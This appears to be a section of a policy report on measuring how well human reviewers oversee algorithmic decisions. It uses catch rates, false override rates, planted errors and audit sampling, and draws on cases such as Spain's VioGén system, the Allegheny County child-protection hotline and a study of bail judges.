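Green wants agencies to show before a launch that their planned oversight works, and they need to keep checking afterwards. Most deployers already have the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, which the software can count automatically. But very good and very bad reviewers can have the same rate.

### The 95% figure from Spain

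Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much police protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditing firm Eticas, reports that officers leave the system's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases, a figure from a 2014 study. Eticas takes this as a sign that officers are delegating their judgement to the system.

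As with Durham's risk scores, frequent agreement could equally be a sign of a good system. Suppose the software sets the level too low in 5% of cases. Officers who raised exactly those levels would agree with it 95% of the time, and so would officers who raised the level in a random 5% of cases. The rules did not let officers lower the level, so the figure also counts as agreement every case in which an officer thought it was too high. Eticas has better evidence in research that found officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload. The scores are unlikely to have become more accurate at the same time.

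The women's later outcomes also do not show how many of the risk ratings an attentive officer would have raised. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a report that about 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those at "low" risk later reported further harm. Lobna Hemid, whom the system had rated as low risk, went home without further protection, and her attacker killed her seven weeks later. Some of these ratings may still have been reasonable given what the police knew, because a low risk is not zero.

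Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from Spain's interior ministry, abolished the negligible risk level from 30 June 2025, partly because some women at that level later suffered assaults that could be serious. Officers can still raise a level but not lower it, and they may raise it when they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. To judge whether they do this well, the ministry would need to know how often such signs were present.

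### Two rates instead of one

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For the benefits office, the simplest version of that test is to compare the number of wrong decisions before and after review.

Let e be the software's error rate, h the reviewers' catch rate and f their false override rate. Without review, a share e of decisions is wrong. After review, the wrong decisions are the errors that reviewers missed, e × (1 − h), plus the correct decisions that they spoiled, f × (1 − e). The total is smaller than e only if

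h × e > f × (1 − e)

This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that overriding a wrong decision always produces a right one. The table applies it to two possible teams in the benefits office, where 400 of 10,000 outputs are wrong.

| | First team (h = 30%, f = 2%) | Second team (h = 60%, f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 120 | 240 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 192 | 96 |
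| Override rate | 3.12% | 3.36% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 472 | 256 |

The override rates are almost the same, but the first team adds 72 errors and the second removes 144.

With an error rate of 4%, reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions only if their catch rate is more than 24 times their false override rate. Reviewers who spoil 2% of correct decisions must therefore catch more than 48% of the errors. If the vendor cut the error rate to 0.4%, reviewers who spoiled more than about 0.4% of correct decisions would make things worse even if they caught every error. A software update may therefore make a useful team harmful, so the office should repeat the test whenever the error rate changes.

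The inequality means that review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The share of correct overrides is 38% in the first team and 71% in the second. An office can calculate this share without knowing the software's error rate, although it will not learn how many errors its reviewers missed.

An organisation needs to know both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct decisions, because the two rates usually rise together. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather clues until they have enough evidence to intervene. A reviewer who starts to act on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

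### Finding out what reviewers catch

Planting errors gives the most direct estimate of the catch rate and also helps to keep reviewers alert. If reviewers correct 50 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate for such errors is 50%, give or take about 10 points. To find 100 real errors, the office would have to recheck about 2,500 randomly chosen files. But the office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and reviewers are probably worse at spotting the others. Planting also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers better at spotting them, so the catch rate could fall when the planting stops. To estimate the false override rate, the office can plant closed files that two experts have confirmed as correct.

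In blind re-decision, an experienced official decides a random sample of claims from the documents, without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant in a test. However, the official will make mistakes too. If the software got 40 of 1,000 claims wrong and the official misjudged 2% of the other 960, the official would disagree with about 19 correct outputs. A panel should therefore settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors.

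The office can also audit completed reviews, and will learn more if it samples overrides and confirmations separately. Suppose it has the first team but does not know its catch rate or false override rate. In one month the team makes 312 overrides and 9,688 confirmations. Auditors find that 38 of 100 sampled overrides were right and 14 of 500 sampled confirmations were wrong. If the samples are representative, over the whole month the team corrected about 119 errors, overrode about 193 correct decisions and missed about 271 errors. That gives a catch rate of about 30% and a false override rate of about 2%.

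The estimated catch rate depends on only 14 missed errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%. The finding that fewer than half of the overrides were right is more certain, because it holds even after allowing for chance. The office can learn this by rechecking only the overrides, which takes 33 hours at 20 minutes a file. Rechecking the 500 confirmations would take another 167 hours. An office without time for both every month could recheck overrides monthly and confirmations twice a year.

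*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, instead measures whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The benefits office could test this by giving reviewers closed files, each with a randomly chosen recommendation. If reviewers refused 70% of claims when shown a recommendation to refuse, and 30% of similar claims when shown a recommendation to approve, the recommendation would be deciding a large share of the cases. This test measures how much recommendations influence reviewers, not how accurate the decisions are, and good advice should influence reviewers.

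Asking reviewers how well they check is much less useful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Records of reviewing time can show that someone approved a claim in eight seconds, too fast to have read it, but not that someone spent 20 minutes on the wrong documents.

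### How many cases to check

If a fault affects 1% of decisions, the chance that none of n random cases contains it is 0.99^n. This first falls below 5% when n is 299, so auditors need 299 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Dividing 3 by the fault's frequency gives the approximate number of cases needed. The childcare refund fault causes 60 wrong refusals in 10,000 decisions, or 0.6%, so auditors would need about 500 cases. They would still have to recognise the fault, and one example may look like an isolated slip.

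The number of cases checked matters much more than their share of the total. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate. In the benefits office, that means checking 1,000 decisions a month, which is plenty to find a fault that affects 1% of decisions. An agency that made 200 decisions a month would check only 20, and would have roughly an 80% chance of missing the same fault.

A sample large enough for the office as a whole may be too small for particular groups. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 decisions concern seasonal workers, and 40 of those are wrong. A random sample of 500 decisions would include about ten of the 200. Even with one in five wrong, there would be an 11% chance that the ten included no error. The office should therefore sample such groups separately.

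An average catch rate can also hide a much lower rate for one group. The second team catches 240 of the month's 400 errors, or 60%. If 40 of those 400 errors affect seasonal workers and the team catches only 6 of them, its catch rate is 15% for seasonal workers and 65% (234 of 360) for other claimants.

### Unequal harms and disputed answers

A family may lose its home because of a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken approval may cost the office 50 euros. The first team corrects 120 errors and makes 192, but it may still be useful if it mostly corrects mistakes like the refusal and mostly makes mistakes like the approval. It does more good than harm if the errors it corrects are on average more than 1.6 times as bad as those it makes. Auditors can calculate this threshold, but the named owner of the decision should decide how much worse one mistake is than another. The owner should do this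 before the results arrive, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose weights that make the review look worthwhile.

VioGén lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, which reflects a similar judgement that failing to protect a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who is safe. But unnecessary protection takes up limited police resources that other women need.

Sometimes there is no correct answer to compare a decision with. According to Eticas, VioGén's designers set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection. Whether a woman counts as "medium" risk therefore depends partly on how much protection the police can provide. In the benefits office, two officials may reasonably disagree about whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

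For such decisions, the office could have three people decide the same 100 files independently. If all three agree on 70 files, a reviewer who decided one of those differently has probably made a mistake. For the other 30, the office can ask whether the reviewer gave lawful reasons and treated similar families alike. Three colleagues can share a prejudice, so their agreement does not prove that a decision was right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining figures with a qualitative review of cases.

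### When hotline workers resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether officials notice errors in real work. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The fault sometimes fed the model zeros instead of a family's real data, so staff saw the wrong score.

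*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers were well placed to do this because they had heard the call and, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), could look up the correct information in the county's data systems. The study counted a score as wrong when the model had used wrong data, so it does not show that workers could improve on a correctly calculated score. The workers were in much the same position as a benefits reviewer who can see from a bank statement that the software has counted a childcare refund as income.

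Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool did not significantly change such disparities. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared the workers with the algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the workers before and after they had it. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate.

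### When judges' overrides made things worse

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the decisions of bail judges in a large American city with those an algorithm would have made. Judges who release more defendants will usually see more of them miss court or commit another crime, so comparing these totals would favour strict judges. The study therefore matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm's decision was to release the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

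Nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved by comparing what happened under judges with different release rates.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

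The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so their override rates would not have shown which judges were better at overriding it. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

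*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence about the better judges only suggestive, because the study included just 62 judges, and ten per cent of 62 is about six people. Work by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, also gives reason for caution about overrides. In it, people who monitored recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones, the opposite of what happened on the hotline.

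A likely reason for the difference is that the hotline workers could see the true data behind a faulty score, whereas the judges were disagreeing with predictions that usually had no such fault. The benefits office should therefore check overrides that cite a document separately from those based on an impression of the claimant. It would probably find more mistakes in the second group.

The office should also check how often each reviewer's overrides are right. With 312 overrides a month among ten people, each makes about 94 in three months, enough to tell someone who is right 38% of the time from someone who is right 71% of the time. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled people and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. The office could require a colleague to agree before a weaker reviewer's override takes effect. That would prevent some bad overrides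 but still let the reviewer flag a real error.

### How targets distort the figures

Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, argued that the more an organisation relies on a figure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it. Suppose the head of operations thinks the second team's override rate of 3.36% is too low and demands 5%. The team already corrects every error it can find, so to reach 500 overrides it has to change 260 correct decisions instead of 96. After review, 420 decisions are wrong, more than if nobody had reviewed them.

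The override rate can also change when the quality of checking has not, as it did for the judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* before elections. What appears on the screen also affects the rate, as with the recommendations that Kentucky added to its bail scores. If the benefits office redesigned its screen, last year's override rate would no longer be a fair comparison.

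Targets for the catch rate are safer than targets for the override rate, but managers can meet them by counting only arithmetic mistakes as errors or by keeping difficult claims out of the audit. Setting targets for both the catch rate and the false override rate helps, because reviewers who catch more errors by overriding more freely will also raise their false override rate. The override rate is still a useful warning sign. If it suddenly fell from 3% to 0.5%, a manager should find out whether the software had improved or the reviewers had stopped reading the claims.

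### Who should do the auditing

As with a root-cause review, neither the head of operations nor the vendor should choose the audit sample or decide what counts as an error.

VioGén shows that auditors need access to data as well as independence. Eticas notes that most studies of the system are by researchers who helped develop it or people with ties to the ministry or the police. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports the same criticism, although a researcher interviewed for the article said the published findings had been relatively positive. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which never took place. It then audited the system from outside, using public records of women killed by partners or former partners, as well as interviews. Without the police data, it could not establish how often officers were wrong to leave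 a risk level unchanged. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the ministry could have chosen another auditor.

Allegheny County, by contrast, disclosed its software fault, and outside researchers could use its records to study how staff had responded. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are common but that organisations seldom admit to them.

The cheapest option for the benefits office would probably be to have internal auditors check the regular samples and a national audit office recheck some of their files each year. The outside auditors should include files in which the internal auditors found nothing wrong. A second check proved valuable under New York's hiring law, where the state's auditors found many potential breaches that the city's own department had missed.

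The EDPS checklist calls for an independent audit that covers the operators' role as well as the software. Auditors therefore need the original logs, including any that the vendor holds, and the right to draw their own sample. They also need to interview reviewers without a manager in the room, since the logs will not show whether a team leader discourages overrides.
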